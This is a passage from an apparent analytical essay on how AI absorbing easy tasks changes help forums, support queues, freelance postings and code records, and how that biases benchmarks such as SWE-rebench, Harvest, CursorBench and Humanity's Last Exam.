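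*Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet* (Helic and Santos, 2025), an older study with a different grader, offers a partial check. Helic and Santos trained a classifier on 2,360 programming puzzles, with solutions in four languages, from LeetCode, a practice site that labels its puzzles easy, medium or hard. They then applied it to Stack Overflow questions from the six months before and after ChatGPT's release, with the previous year as a comparison. Easy questions became less likely and medium ones more likely, while hard ones showed no clear trend. The average question grew from about 39 lines to 43.5.

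The classifier scored 0.95 out of 1 in testing, but the test used LeetCode puzzles, which look quite different from real questions. The same puzzle also appeared up to four times, once for each programming language. If copies of one puzzle ended up in both the training and the test data, the score is too high. The measured effects were also modest. For example, Java questions became more difficult by 11% of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much individual questions vary. The findings of Helic and Santos, since published in a peer-reviewed journal, agree with those of Han and colleagues on the loss of easy questions in the first six months, but they do not cover the much larger shift that Han and colleagues report by 2025.

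Sharma and Li's result is useful here because it needs no grader, only a count of which tags users had combined before. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* found that posts received similar votes before and after ChatGPT, and interpreted this as a sign that the chatbot wasn't replacing only duplicates and poor questions. This is consistent with the loss of easy questions, because a simple question that thousands of people share can earn many votes.

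There is good evidence that questions have become less routine, and AI is the most likely main cause. The size of the fall in basic questions is much less certain, because the estimate comes from one grader with limited testing.

### Customer support at Alibaba

A help forum shows which questions people stop asking, but not who or what handled them instead. The best evidence on that comes from a randomised experiment on Taobao, an online marketplace owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*.

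In August 2024, Alibaba gave 302 of 647 customer-service workers an AI agent that could hold a conversation and carry out tasks. The rest kept answering all their chats themselves. The full data set has 680,676 chats from the 17 days the agent ran and the two weeks before. Alibaba's system marked a chat as eligible for AI if it concerned a standardised issue that the agent could resolve on its own. All other chats went to people. The workers with AI supervised the agent's chats and could take over at any time.

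As in the ticket example, the routing rule sent standard cases to the AI. But only 5.8% of chats were eligible (their share of working time may have been different), and the agent finished 35% of the 11,069 chats it handled without a person stepping in. If the workers with AI received the usual share of eligible chats, the agent removed only about 2% of their cases. Even if all of those were easy, a queue that was half easy before would still have been 49% easy afterwards. The agent removed too few cases to produce a change like the one on Stack Overflow.

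A rule-based chatbot sorted customers' problems before they reached the queue and passed on only those it couldn't resolve. Support tickets from before the current generation of AI may therefore already exclude the cases that automation could handle.

It is also hard to tell when a case has left the human record. Across the data set, 43% of chats led to another contact about the same issue within seven days. The rate was about the same for chats the AI agent finished alone as for similar chats that people handled. Some of the customers who came back presumably reached a person, so a case counted as absorbed by AI could still enter the human record later. Customers also rated the agent's unaided chats 0.86 points lower on a five-point scale. A company that responded to such ratings by sending fewer cases to AI would put easy ones back into the human queue.

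### When the ticket contains a failed attempt

In the ticket example, a case that model A failed to resolve reached a person unchanged. The Alibaba data suggest this is often unrealistic. By the time a person takes over, the customer may have answered several useless questions, received wrong advice and lost patience.

Wang and colleagues sorted the agent's escalated chats by why a person got involved. Monitoring software detected a request beyond the agent's abilities in 44.1% of all the agent's chats, and frustration or distrust in 8.6%. In another 12.3%, the human supervisor stepped in before the software raised an alarm. The team then matched each chat with a similar one from a worker without AI, using twelve characteristics of the chat, the customer and the worker.

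| How the person got involved | Change in chat length | Change in customer rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Software found a technical limit | +19.1% | none detectable |
| Software found frustration | +40.8% | −0.93 |
| Supervisor stepped in | +9.5% | −0.52 |

Wang and colleagues report these percentages from a logarithmic scale, on which small changes are close to percentage changes but large ones aren't. Converted exactly, the three increases are about 21%, 50% and 10%.

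The extra length may be because the agent failed on chats that were difficult from the start, which is the selection effect from the ticket example, or because its failure made ordinary chats difficult. Matching chats by type of issue removes only some of the selection effect. A customer who was already furious about a late parcel would be more likely to set off the frustration alarm, whatever the agent did.

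The supervisors' own interventions give some support to the second reason. Supervisors tended to step in early, while customers were only moderately annoyed, and those chats had the smallest increase in length. Those customers were also slightly less likely to come back about the same problem, though that result was statistically weak. But supervisors chose which chats to enter and may have picked the ones they could save.

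A longer chat doesn't necessarily mean more work for the person. After taking over a chat with a frustrated customer, workers contributed about 5.1 rounds of conversation on average, 43% of the total. The average chat in the whole data set had 7.2 rounds, so the person often did less than a full chat's worth of talking, even though the conversation was much longer than usual. Measuring human effort by total length would overstate it.

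The human answers in these records may also be worse. When customers were frustrated, workers sent fewer messages than after other escalations and took less initiative in finding information and offering solutions. Wang and colleagues suggest that the workers saw little chance of rescuing the conversation. A benchmark that used these replies as reference solutions would grade new models against some of the less careful work in the archive.

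The builder would also have to decide where the task begins. Suppose a customer asks about a missing refund, the agent twice explains the wrong procedure, and a worker then finds the payment. The builder could give a new model the whole conversation up to the handover, which tests whether it can repair the old agent's mistakes. Starting from the first message alone tests whether the model can find the refund, but leaves out details that the customer supplied later. A model could score quite differently on the two versions.

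The first version may be particularly hard for AI. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang and Narayandas (2026), which found that AI assistance in online chats improved response speed and customers' mood in some cases but performed poorly when customers needed help after an earlier service failure. If newer models have the same weakness, a failed AI attempt makes a ticket harder for the next AI attempt as well.

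At Alibaba this affected few tickets, since escalated chats made up roughly 4% of what was left for the workers with AI. If half of all chats were eligible and the success rate stayed the same, the agent would resolve 17.5% of all chats and pass 32.5% to workers. Then 39% of the chats that workers handled would include a failed attempt by the agent. This calculation is hypothetical, and a company would be unlikely to give half its chats to an agent that failed on two-thirds of them. A better agent would fail less often, but it would also be given more chats.

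### Easier chats and fuller queues

Other findings complicate the idea that AI leaves people with fewer and harder cases. In the Alibaba experiment, the chats that AI was never allowed to work on became 1.8% shorter for workers who had the agent, and their ratings rose by 0.09 points. The mix of issues was stable, so the cases probably weren't easier. The workers had more attention for them because they normally handled about three chats at once, and with AI taking some of the load, they switched away from each remaining chat less often.

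This conflicts with Bainbridge's worry that people get worse at the remaining work once the rest is automated. But seventeen days are too short for skills to fade, and these workers still handled most of their chats from start to finish. Even so, a benchmark that measures difficulty by human working time would have rated the same kind of chat slightly easier after Alibaba introduced its agent.

The human support queue can also grow. *Replacing Rule-Based Bots with AI Agents* (K R, Kausikan and colleagues, 2026) compares the seven months before and the seven months after a company that sells software to other businesses replaced its old support chatbot with an AI agent. More tickets reached human staff afterwards, and troubleshooting made up a larger share of their work.

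One possible explanation for the new agent passing on more cases is that it recognised when customers needed a person, while the old bot had stopped many of them without helping. There was no comparison group, so the increase could also have come from new customers or a faulty product. K R and colleagues call their findings early and give no figures in their summary. But the shift towards troubleshooting is in the expected direction, and the mix of cases is what matters for a benchmark, since the share of easy cases can shrink even as the queue grows.

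AI may also add to people's work when it fails to recognise speech. According to Wang and colleagues, an earlier field experiment by Wang, Huang and others (2023) found that voice-based AI in a call centre reduced complaints in some cases, but that speech recognition failures increased demand for human service. Those calls may be very simple, such as a request to change a delivery address from someone whose accent the AI couldn't recognise. The human record would then keep some easy cases for a reason unrelated to their difficulty.

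### Freelance job postings

Freelance markets give a broader but less detailed view. Clients post work they want to pay someone to do, so tasks they now do themselves with AI should become rarer among the postings. Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026), in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, compared what people do in ChatGPT with the jobs that clients post on the freelance platform Upwork. The team works for OpenAI and Upwork, which both have a commercial interest in how people read the results.

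Content writing followed the expected pattern. It was about three times as common in ChatGPT use as in Upwork postings from early 2023, and over the next two years its postings fell more than twice as fast as postings overall. Of 63 categories of work, 43 broadly fit this pattern, either being relatively common in ChatGPT use and losing share on Upwork or being relatively uncommon and gaining share.

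Of the other 20 categories, six gained share despite relatively frequent ChatGPT use, and 14 lost share without it. Web development lost the most share of any category between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, yet it made up less than half a percent of the ChatGPT conversations. AI may still have contributed to that loss, because programmers often use specialised coding tools, which this comparison doesn't cover. Postings can also decline because a type of software goes out of fashion.

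Peer-reviewed research supports the general link between AI and lost freelance work. Chin and colleagues cite Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), who found that employment and earnings fell among freelancers in the categories most exposed to AI, and Yiu and colleagues (2026), who found that exposed freelancers moved away from their old fields and bid on higher-value contracts. Neither finding shows whether the jobs that remain within a category are harder than the ones that disappeared.

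Budgets offer a rough test because small jobs tend to be cheap. If AI had taken mainly the small writing jobs, the average budget of the rest should have risen, narrowing the gap with programming jobs, which have higher budgets. *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023) found no significant change in that gap after ChatGPT's release. However, the remaining writing jobs may have been larger while clients paid less for the same amount of work, so that the two effects offset each other.

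Later Upwork figures better support the idea that the remaining jobs are bigger, but only indirectly. Fixed-price budgets are about 52% higher for AI-related postings than for others in the same category and month, and hourly contracts for AI-related work involve about 41% more hours. These figures compare jobs that call for AI skills or tools with jobs that don't, rather than the same kind of job before and after AI. A benchmark drawn from 2026 postings would probably contain less blog writing than one from 2023, and more work that involves AI itself. It is still unknown whether its remaining writing tasks would be harder.

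## What do benchmarks built from pull requests and coding sessions contain now?

People build coding benchmarks mostly from pull requests and logged coding sessions. Few use Stack Overflow questions, which have changed a lot. How AI affects these benchmarks depends on whether the builder leaves out changes that AI wrote, includes changes regardless of who wrote them, or deliberately collects sessions in which someone worked with an AI agent. As the support-desk example showed, that choice can greatly change a model's score. Companies and researchers have now taken all three approaches with real code.

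### Leaving out what AI wrote

Databricks, a data-processing software company, built a private benchmark to decide which coding agents its engineers should use. Gaba, Mathur and colleagues described it in July 2026, in *Benchmarking Coding Agents on Databricks’ Multi-Million Line Codebase*. They started with recently merged pull requests and removed those from bots and service accounts, as well as those generated entirely by AI. They then kept only changes that touched a few modules and came with good tests. They rewrote each description as a request, cut any explanation of the solution, held the tests back for grading, and checked every task by hand.

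A benchmark made this way contains residual cases and work that people and AI did together. The rule excludes only changes that came entirely from AI, so if an agent drafts a fix and an engineer corrects one line, the change can presumably stay. Databricks says it is adopting AI aggressively, so shared work could make up much of the sample.

The company also logged what engineers asked coding agents to do. It rated about a quarter of the requests as low-complexity and about 60% as medium, leaving roughly 15% that were harder. These figures describe the work people give to agents, while the benchmark excludes changes that agents completed alone. Gaba and colleagues don't rate the benchmark's own tasks this way, so it is unclear how many simple ones remain. Their examples of simple work are flipping a flag and updating a configuration file. The filters could remove such tasks either because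 an agent completed them alone or because they lack a good test.

The benchmark isn't especially hard, though. Claude Opus 4.8 passes 87% of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 5 passes 81%. Removing AI's work doesn't guarantee a difficult test if the other filters select for contained, well-tested changes.

When a model already scores high, including the missing AI-generated changes also couldn't raise its score much. Suppose AI had generated half of all the otherwise suitable changes, and Opus 4.8 would pass all of that half. Including them would raise its score from 87% to 93.5%. If it had scored 50% on the human-written half, including them would raise its score by 25 points, to 75%. Leaving out AI's work can therefore bias scores most on benchmarks where models still do badly.

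Gaba and colleagues concluded that Databricks should send more work to cheaper models. Their sample may underrepresent the simple requests that would go to those models, but this probably makes the conclusion safer. A cheap model that can handle the changes people had to work on should usually handle the ones an agent finished alone.

#### Can a builder tell who wrote the code?

How well a filter can select human work depends on the quality of the information about who did the work. Databricks knows its own bots and service accounts, and it logs its engineers' use of coding agents through a single gateway. Meta goes further and records when a developer accepts AI-generated code and whether that code remains in the final change.

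Public repositories show much less about which code AI wrote. A commit normally carries the name of the account that submitted it. Pull requests that an agent opens under its own account are easy to spot, but code that a person accepts from an agent in an editor and then submits looks the same as code the person typed. Counting pull requests from agent accounts therefore gives a minimum for AI's share of public code, and the true share could be much higher.

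Suppose AI wrote 400 of 1,000 merged changes, 200 of them under agent accounts. Filtering out those accounts leaves 800 changes, a quarter of them still written by AI. If people let agents work alone on simple jobs but supervise them on difficult ones and submit the results under their own accounts, the filter removes the easy AI-written changes and keeps the hard ones, which makes the sample harder.

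A program that guesses authorship from the code itself could catch some of the remaining 200, but it would also wrongly flag some human changes. If it flagged 10% of the 600 human changes, the builder would lose 60 valid tasks. These might well be the most conventional ones, since routine code contains little evidence of who wrote it, and they may also be easier than average.

### Taking whatever gets merged

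SWE-rebench, a refreshed benchmark from the cloud company Nebius, does not filter tasks by who wrote the fix. Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-rebench*, require each pull request to be merged, resolve a reported issue in a Python project, and include tests. For the benchmark itself, the fix may change no more than three files and contain no more than 500 words, and a language model must have rated the task as low or moderate in difficulty. None of the data fields published with each task records who wrote the fix. A reader could check the original pull request, because the task's identifier usually includes its number.

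The benchmark can therefore include fixes by people, by AI, and by both together. This mix is closer to the full intake than fixes by people or AI alone, so the opposite errors from absorbed and residual cases can partly offset each other. But the benchmark still omits work that nobody finished and work that never began with a written issue.

Requiring a linked issue excludes many pull requests. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026), a later and larger collection covering 20 programming languages, began with 29.5 million pull requests. About 8.6 million had tests, but only 806,000 had both tests and a linked issue. The final set has 32,079 tasks, or about one for every 920 pull requests. If people stop filing reports for bugs that an agent can fix immediately, the easy cases disappear before anyone applies a filter. These counts can't show whether this is happening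 because they combine all years. The tasks date from 2014 to 2025, so many are older than today's coding agents.

#### Have the tasks become harder?

SWE-rebench's filters would make it hard to see a shift in public projects towards large, difficult changes, because the limits on files, length and rated difficulty would keep many of those changes out. Scores could then stay steady because the filters had stayed the same, even though the work had changed.

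The cleanest comparison is by Badertdinov and colleagues, who ran 13 model setups on tasks from January 2025 and on tasks from March and April 2025. The average success rate was 12.5% on the earlier tasks and 13.0% on the later ones. GPT-4.1 was the only model with a noticeable drop, from 31.1% to 26.7%. The later tasks were therefore not harder overall, but the two sets were only a few months apart, and coding agents were much weaker then than they are now.

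More recent results are harder to interpret. On the SWE-rebench leaderboard, Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, solved 37.9% of the tasks from January 2026 and 58.5% of those from February. The February tasks may have been easier, but in the same update the operators also removed a limit of 80 steps, dropped a worked demonstration from the instructions, and, for some tasks, began supplying the names of functions that the tests call. Either removing the limit or supplying the names could raise scores, even on identical tasks.

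Gemini 3 Flash Preview fell from 57.6% on the December tasks to 52.5% in February. February had only 57 tasks, so scores depend heavily on which tasks were included. For a model that solves about 58%, this sampling variation gives a standard error of roughly 6.5 percentage points. The leaderboard's margin for Kimi K2.5 is only 0.66 points because it covers only the variation between repeated runs on the same tasks. Chance could easily explain Gemini's drop. Kimi's rise is probably too large for chance alone, but the new rules could account for it.

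Larger batches of tasks will help detect drift. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* reports that an update covering March, April and part of May 2026 added 110 tasks. Andriushchenko (2026), in *swe-rebench/swe-rebench-leaderboard*, reports that the collection had 860 tasks by June and that its operators filter them for "quality, difficulty, and reproducibility". A good test for drift would be to run one model on every month's tasks under fixed rules. The model would need to be older than all of the tasks, so that memorised answers couldn't raise its scores on the earlier ones. This would show whether the benchmark had become harder, though the difficulty filter could still hide a change in the underlying work.

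The same problem affects comparisons with older benchmarks. DeepSeek-V3-0324 solved 39.7% of SWE-bench Verified but only 21.3% of the SWE-rebench tasks from March and April 2025. Badertdinov and colleagues suggest that contamination may have inflated some of the older scores. They also acknowledge that their automated process lets in some badly described or unsolvable tasks, whereas people screened the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. A different mix of tasks could also explain part of the gap.

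### Collecting sessions with an agent

*REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns Meta engineers' sessions with a coding assistant into test tasks. Harvest, the first benchmark built with this system, draws almost entirely on work involving AI. Each task consists of the exact prompt an engineer typed, and tests check the code that the evaluated model writes in response.

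The main filters are as follows:

- The session must have led to a code change that reviewers approved and the engineer merged.
- The change must come from a single conversation, and for Harvest that conversation must contain only one prompt from the engineer.
- The prompt must ask for something that tests can check, which rules out documentation, explanations of code, and changes that affect only a program's appearance.
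- Meta must be able to undo the change cleanly in today's codebase, so that the model under evaluation can't see the answer.
- At least one relevant test must fail without the change, in a run that follows two warm-up runs.

These rules reduce tens of thousands of changes to 132 tasks.

The first two rules favour work that the agent could already do. A session drops out if the agent misunderstood the request and the engineer had to explain again, because it then has a second prompt. It also drops out if the engineer gave up and wrote the code by hand, because no merged change came from the session. The remaining sessions are mostly ones where the agent got the work right, or nearly right, on the first attempt. These are close to absorbed cases, although an engineer still asked for the work and approved it.

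Jha and colleagues acknowledge part of this, warning that their solve rates apply to work that is probably cleaner and better specified than production work as a whole. They don't report how models do on the sessions they excluded, so the size of the bias is unknown. They also present the single-prompt rule as a choice for this first study that others could relax. Relaxing it would bring back some tasks that needed a second attempt, but the requirement for a merged change would still exclude complete failures.

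#### Why models still fail at this work

Five leading models solved 42.9% to 58.2% of the tasks in Harvest, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved the most. Scores this low seem odd if an earlier agent had already done most of the work.

The engineers' help may be part of the answer. Meta measures how much of each change came from AI, but Jha and colleagues mention no minimum AI share for a task to qualify. An engineer could have repaired the agent's code before submitting it, and the model under evaluation gets no such help.

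The agent being tested also has less information than the original agent, which could see the engineer's local files, including unsubmitted edits. Harvest doesn't restore those edits, though Jha and colleagues plan to add them. The rest of the code may have changed too, because Meta removes the old solution from the current codebase instead of going back to the original version.

A short prompt, such as a request to fix a search filter, might also leave room for several acceptable results. The engineer could look at the original result and approve it, but the tests may accept only behaviour that matches that result. A new model that makes another reasonable choice would then fail.

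Harvest's selection rules therefore make its tasks easier than the full range of requests, but its grading and missing context make them harder than they were for the engineer's original agent. There's no reason to expect these effects to cancel out, so the top score of 58.2% isn't a good estimate of how much of Meta's programming work an agent can do.

Having to undo each change adds another bias. If engineers have since edited the same lines, Meta often can't remove the old solution cleanly and has to drop the task. Frequently changed code is therefore likely to be underrepresented, and more so as tasks age. Meta regularly replaces old tasks for this reason. This keeps the benchmark usable, but scores from different editions are based on different work.

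#### Keeping the failed sessions

*RealClawBench* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes a broader sample of agent sessions, using logs from one organisation whose employees work with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can edit files and run commands. Lv, Li and colleagues kept sessions in which they could tell what the user wanted, rebuild the files involved, check the result automatically and publish the task safely. They didn't require the agent to have succeeded. They removed duplicates when a user tried the same task repeatedly, which should still leave one copy of a task that the agent kept getting wrong.

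A benchmark like this represents everything employees gave the agent, including the tasks it failed. It leaves out the work they never gave the agent, either because they expected it to fail or because they preferred to do the work themselves.

Lv and colleagues reduced 76,155 sessions to the 281 tasks in RealClawBench, then checked whether the mix had changed. They compared the type of task, the number of user messages, the number of tools available and the number of times the agent used them. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap, was below 0.05 for all four. They also compared the benchmark's task categories with those of requests in a later set of 11,638 sessions that contributed no tasks. RealClawBench's distance from those requests was 0.120, compared with 0.640 for SWE-bench.

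This is more checking than most builders do, but none of the four measures is of difficulty. The 281 tasks could match the original sessions in type and length and still be easier, just as the leftover medium tickets in the worked example were harder than their label suggested. Lv and colleagues note that tasks relying on private services, passwords or graphical programs are more likely to drop out or be simplified. Claude Opus 4.7 solves 65.8% of the tasks that remain.

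### Why the tasks in CursorBench grew

CursorBench also uses sessions with an agent, but its tasks are much larger. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, takes them from its own engineers' work. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) includes a task in which an engineer complains that a program reports failure after three attempts, even though the second and third succeeded. The engineer points to a section of code and some logs and asks for a fix. The logs contain unrelated warnings, and the fault is in a separate tool that converts the code for older systems. The converted program stores the first error and raises it again after a later attempt succeeds. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, an article about Cursor's use of its models, mentions an even shorter request, an error trace followed by the word "fix".

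The median reference solution in CursorBench changes 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 in two public benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multilingual. The other collections fall between these in solution size. CursorBench's requests are much shorter than those in the public benchmarks, with a median of 390 characters compared with 1,185 to 3,055.

| Collection | Source of tasks | Median lines changed |
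|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified and Multilingual | Public issues and their fixes | 7–10 |
| SWE-rebench V2 | Public issues and their fixes | 34 |
| SWE-rebench, full 2025 collection | Public issues and their fixes | 37 |
| Harvest | Single-prompt agent sessions at Meta | 39 |
| CursorBench | Agent sessions at Cursor | 181 |

Harvest and CursorBench both come from engineers working with agents, but their median line counts differ by a factor of more than four. The teams may count lines differently, for example by including or excluding tests. Using agent sessions doesn't by itself produce large tasks, so the rules for choosing sessions, or the way each company works, must greatly affect task size.

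The median CursorBench task also more than doubled in size between the first version and version 3. If the figure of 181 lines refers to version 3, the first version's median was below about 90 lines, already roughly ten times the size of tasks in the public benchmarks. Most of the gap between CursorBench and those benchmarks therefore comes from how Cursor sources and selects its tasks. The growth since the first version could have several causes.

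#### Bigger jobs, harder choices or missing small jobs

Users may be giving agents bigger jobs. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* says developers increasingly delegate long-running commands, data analysis and the monitoring of experiments. Nate Schmidt, who evaluates models at Cursor, told Anthropic for a promotional article that Claude Fable 5 had let the team take on rewrites that nobody could previously justify spending weeks on. The ticket example kept the intake fixed, but better AI can also add large new jobs to it, because people start work they would otherwise have left undone.

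The benchmark's builders may also be choosing harder tasks. Cursor's researchers say each version includes more complex requests, and they want to keep the benchmark from becoming saturated. Builders with that aim will tend to leave out tasks that every model can solve, even if users still send such tasks every day.

Benchmark builders may also drop small jobs that no longer seem worth testing. Suppose a set has seven tasks, which change 10, 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640 lines. The median is 80. If the builder drops the two smallest because all models now solve them, the median doubles to 160, even though nobody has delegated a bigger job and the builder hasn't added a harder task.

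All three explanations may be partly true, and the published figures aren't enough to tell them apart. Cursor would also need to publish the sizes of all its engineers' sessions over the same period. If users are delegating bigger jobs, the whole distribution of session sizes should have moved upwards. If the benchmark's builders are choosing harder tasks, the benchmark tasks should have grown faster than the sessions. If the builders are only dropping small jobs, the benchmark should have fewer small tasks, while its largest tasks stay about the same size.

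In the Databricks logs, engineers still send agents plenty of simple requests. This is weak evidence that if a benchmark has very few small tasks, its builders' choices are probably part of the reason. But Databricks is a different company, and it rated complexity, which isn't the same as the number of lines changed.

Running one model on two versions would show whether the newer tasks are harder, but a lower score on the later version would fit all three explanations. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* gives results only for version 3, where GPT-5.4 leads with 63.9%. Anthropic reports 72.9% for Claude Fable 5 at its maximum effort setting but doesn't name the version. The two scores could therefore differ because of the model, the tasks or the effort setting. Epoch AI, which republishes Cursor's results, lists most models once for each effort level, so a fair comparison across versions would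 also need to use the same effort level.

### When AI wrote the reference solution

Harvest's reference solutions come from sessions with an AI assistant by design, and CursorBench's probably do too. SWE-rebench may also contain AI-written fixes, though how many is unknown. AI involvement in the reference solutions also affects grading.

The tests are the main problem, because they often arrive in the same pull request as the fix. In *SWE-rebench V2*, Badertdinov and colleagues found tests that require specific names the task never mentions, as OpenAI had found in SWE-bench Verified. People write such tests too, but when an agent writes both the fix and the tests, perhaps no one has thought independently about other possible solutions.

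If an agent had fixed the username bug in Django and added a test requiring the new pattern's text to match its own exactly, Grosse's original proposal would fail that test despite being equally correct. Both versions would pass a test that tries a few usernames. Databricks found a similar fault in one of its own tests, which required an exact string, and its engineers rewrote the test by hand to check behaviour.

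The reference solution can also be wrong. If an agent misunderstands a bug and writes tests that expect the wrong behavior, a model that fixes the bug properly will fail them. Review before merging should catch some of these cases. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four open-source maintainers reviewed 296 AI-generated pull requests and would have rejected many that passed the benchmark's tests. An AI-written fix that a careful maintainer merged has therefore met a higher standard than the benchmark applies to new models, which only have to pass the tests.

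If AI produced every reference solution without help, the benchmark would also contain only tasks that some AI system had already completed. It could show whether a new model matches an older one in capability or is more reliable, but not whether it can do something no earlier system could. This doesn't fully apply to Harvest, because engineers could edit the code, but it comes close enough that a perfect score would be little evidence of ability on harder work.

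The record also becomes a less reliable measure of difficulty. A large patch may reflect a hard problem or just an agent that writes a lot of code. In Harvest, the median change is 39 lines, the mean is 698, and one change is 77,879 lines. Jha and colleagues attribute the high mean to a few very large changes written by agents. The time between a bug report and its fix is also a less reliable measure, because it may now reflect how quickly an agent works and how soon someone reviews the result.

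AI can write a task's problem description as well as its solution. Alongside their main collection, Badertdinov and colleagues released more than 120,000 tasks from pull requests with no linked issue. A language model wrote the problem descriptions after seeing both the pull request's description and the fix. Because this method doesn't need a written bug report, it could recover some of the work that people no longer report. But the descriptions may reveal part of the fix, since the model has seen it. In a check of 509 such descriptions, 23% included some detail of the solution that the original problem statement lacked, and 2.4% revealed the solution explicitly. Badertdinov and colleagues therefore recommend these tasks as lower-confidence material for training.

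## Does the bias fall equally on every model compared?

A benchmark built from the tasks left over after people used a model for the ones it could do may rank models in the wrong order, as well as being too hard. It puts that model at a disadvantage, along with others that tend to fail on the same tasks. A benchmark that is too hard for every model could still rank them correctly, which is all that someone choosing between them needs.

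In the support-desk example, model A would score 0% on the 380 tickets it had failed if it gave the same answers again. Two other invented models have the same success rate as A on the full intake. One is closely related to A and resolves 582 of the tickets that A resolved and 38 of those that A failed. The other is unrelated to A and has the same success rate as A in each difficulty band, but its successes are independent of A's.

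| Model | Score on the whole intake | Score on A's leftovers |
|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 0% |
| Close relative of A | 62% | 10% |
| Unrelated model, as good as A | 62% | 36% |
| B, if it resolves everything A did | 74.5% | 33% |

Three equally good models score 0%, 10% and 36%. Model B is clearly the best of the four, but a company that relied on this test would buy the unrelated model.

Samuel Bowman and George Dahl raised this objection in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021), arguing that filtering a test to keep the examples a model fails rewards developers for building models that are "different without being better". For example, a developer could avoid all the data used to train the filtering model. The new model would then make mistakes on different examples, many of which the filter had already removed from the test.

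How much this matters depends on how alike models' failures are. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. In the largest data set, with 349 models, sharing a developer raised that rate by 6.6 percentage points and sharing an architecture raised it by 7.6. In another data set, two closely related Llama models from Meta agreed on 97% of their joint errors. More accurate models also agreed more, so the tasks A leaves over might be unusually hard for strong rivals as well as for A's relatives. Because the study measured agreement only when both models were wrong, it is weaker evidence about how often two models fail on the same question, which is what the table depends on.

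### Failures that were partly luck

Language models often answer the same question differently on different attempts. Suppose A always resolves 540 of the 1,000 tickets, never resolves 300, and has an even chance of resolving each of the other 160. On average it resolves 620 and leaves 380, including 80 of those 160. If someone runs A again on the 380, it will resolve about 40 of them and score 11%.

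This is regression to the mean, in which a group chosen for its extreme results tends to look less extreme when measured again. A company could release the unchanged model under a new name and report a rise from 0% to 11%. On the 620 tickets that A resolved the first time, its score would fall from 100% to about 94% in the same rerun. Rerunning A on the finished test and using that score as the baseline corrects for luck, but the test would still contain too many tickets that reflect A's lasting weaknesses.

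*Beyond the Mean* (2026) found a similar pattern between versions of real models. The newer version mostly did better on questions that the older one usually got wrong, and mostly did worse on questions that the older one usually got right. Chance can't explain everything, though, because regression to the mean gives no reason for the changes to differ by subject as they did. In the Llama family, the newer version got worse at physics and better at law, while in Alibaba's Qwen family it was the other way round.

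### Filtering against one model

Benchmarks deliberately built from models' failures offer the closest available evidence on rankings. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered four existing language tests against 18 models, one at a time. The models, such as BERT and RoBERTa, were much smaller than today's and needed separate training for each task.

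The filter, called AFLite, trains many simple classifiers on the filtering model's internal numerical representations of the examples. It removes the examples that enough of the classifiers get right, then repeats the process on the rest. Phang and colleagues then tested all 18 models on each filtered set.

Most of the models had scored between 80% and 90% on MNLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, where guessing gives about 33%. The ranking also changed with the choice of filtering model. When the filter used the same base model as the system under test, that system usually fell several places and never rose.

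Phang and colleagues offer a harmless explanation for some of the instability. On the hardest sets, scores clustered between 35% and 45%, so a few answers could move a model several places in the ranking. But if noise were the only cause, some models that weren't already at the top should have moved up when they were tested on sets they had been used to filter.

They found the same tendency in Adversarial NLI, where people wrote the examples of the second and third rounds to fool RoBERTa. Most other models scored near chance, while the large version of RoBERTa scored well below it.

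The filtered sets also contained more examples whose labels human annotators had disagreed on, and stronger filtering models left more of them in. A comparison between two good models could therefore depend on the questions with the least certain answers.

### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the best-known recent benchmark of this kind, used a panel of models instead of one to screen difficult academic questions from nearly 1,000 experts. Before human review, the organisers tested each question on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and also tested text-only questions on two smaller or earlier versions of o1. Questions with exact answers went forward only if every model failed, but multiple-choice questions could go forward if one model succeeded, in case it had guessed. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed this screening,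 and the public exam has 2,500 questions.

The panel's scores on the finished exam show regression to the mean. Every model the organisers tested scored above 0%: GPT-4o got 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. *Humanity's Last Exam* attributes such scores to randomness in the models' answers and warns that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

*Humanity's Last Exam baseline*, an informal estimate, puts the score from random guessing at about 4.65%, mostly because of the multiple-choice questions. Three of those four panel members scored no higher. Filtering can produce this result if a model keeps choosing the same wrong option on certain questions, because the exam then collects those questions.

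The filter may also have put the panel behind other models. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* reports results on an earlier, 2,700-question version. Llama 3.2 90B, which wasn't on the panel, scored 5.5%, about twice GPT-4o's score on the final version. Claude 3 Opus, also outside the panel, scored 4.2%, level with its generally stronger successor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A penalty for panel members would produce results like these. But Grok 2 wasn't on the panel either and scored only 3.0%, the two versions differ slightly, and Scale Labs warns against ranking models by small gaps. Running the same models on a sample of the rejected questions would be a much better test.

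The original panel matters less for today's comparisons because models have improved a lot. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* lists Claude Fable 5 at 55.5%. But new rounds of filtering can create new penalties. According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a regularly updated version of the exam replaced some easy questions with harder ones in its September 2026 edition. If questions counted as easy because current models answered them correctly, those models are now at a disadvantage.

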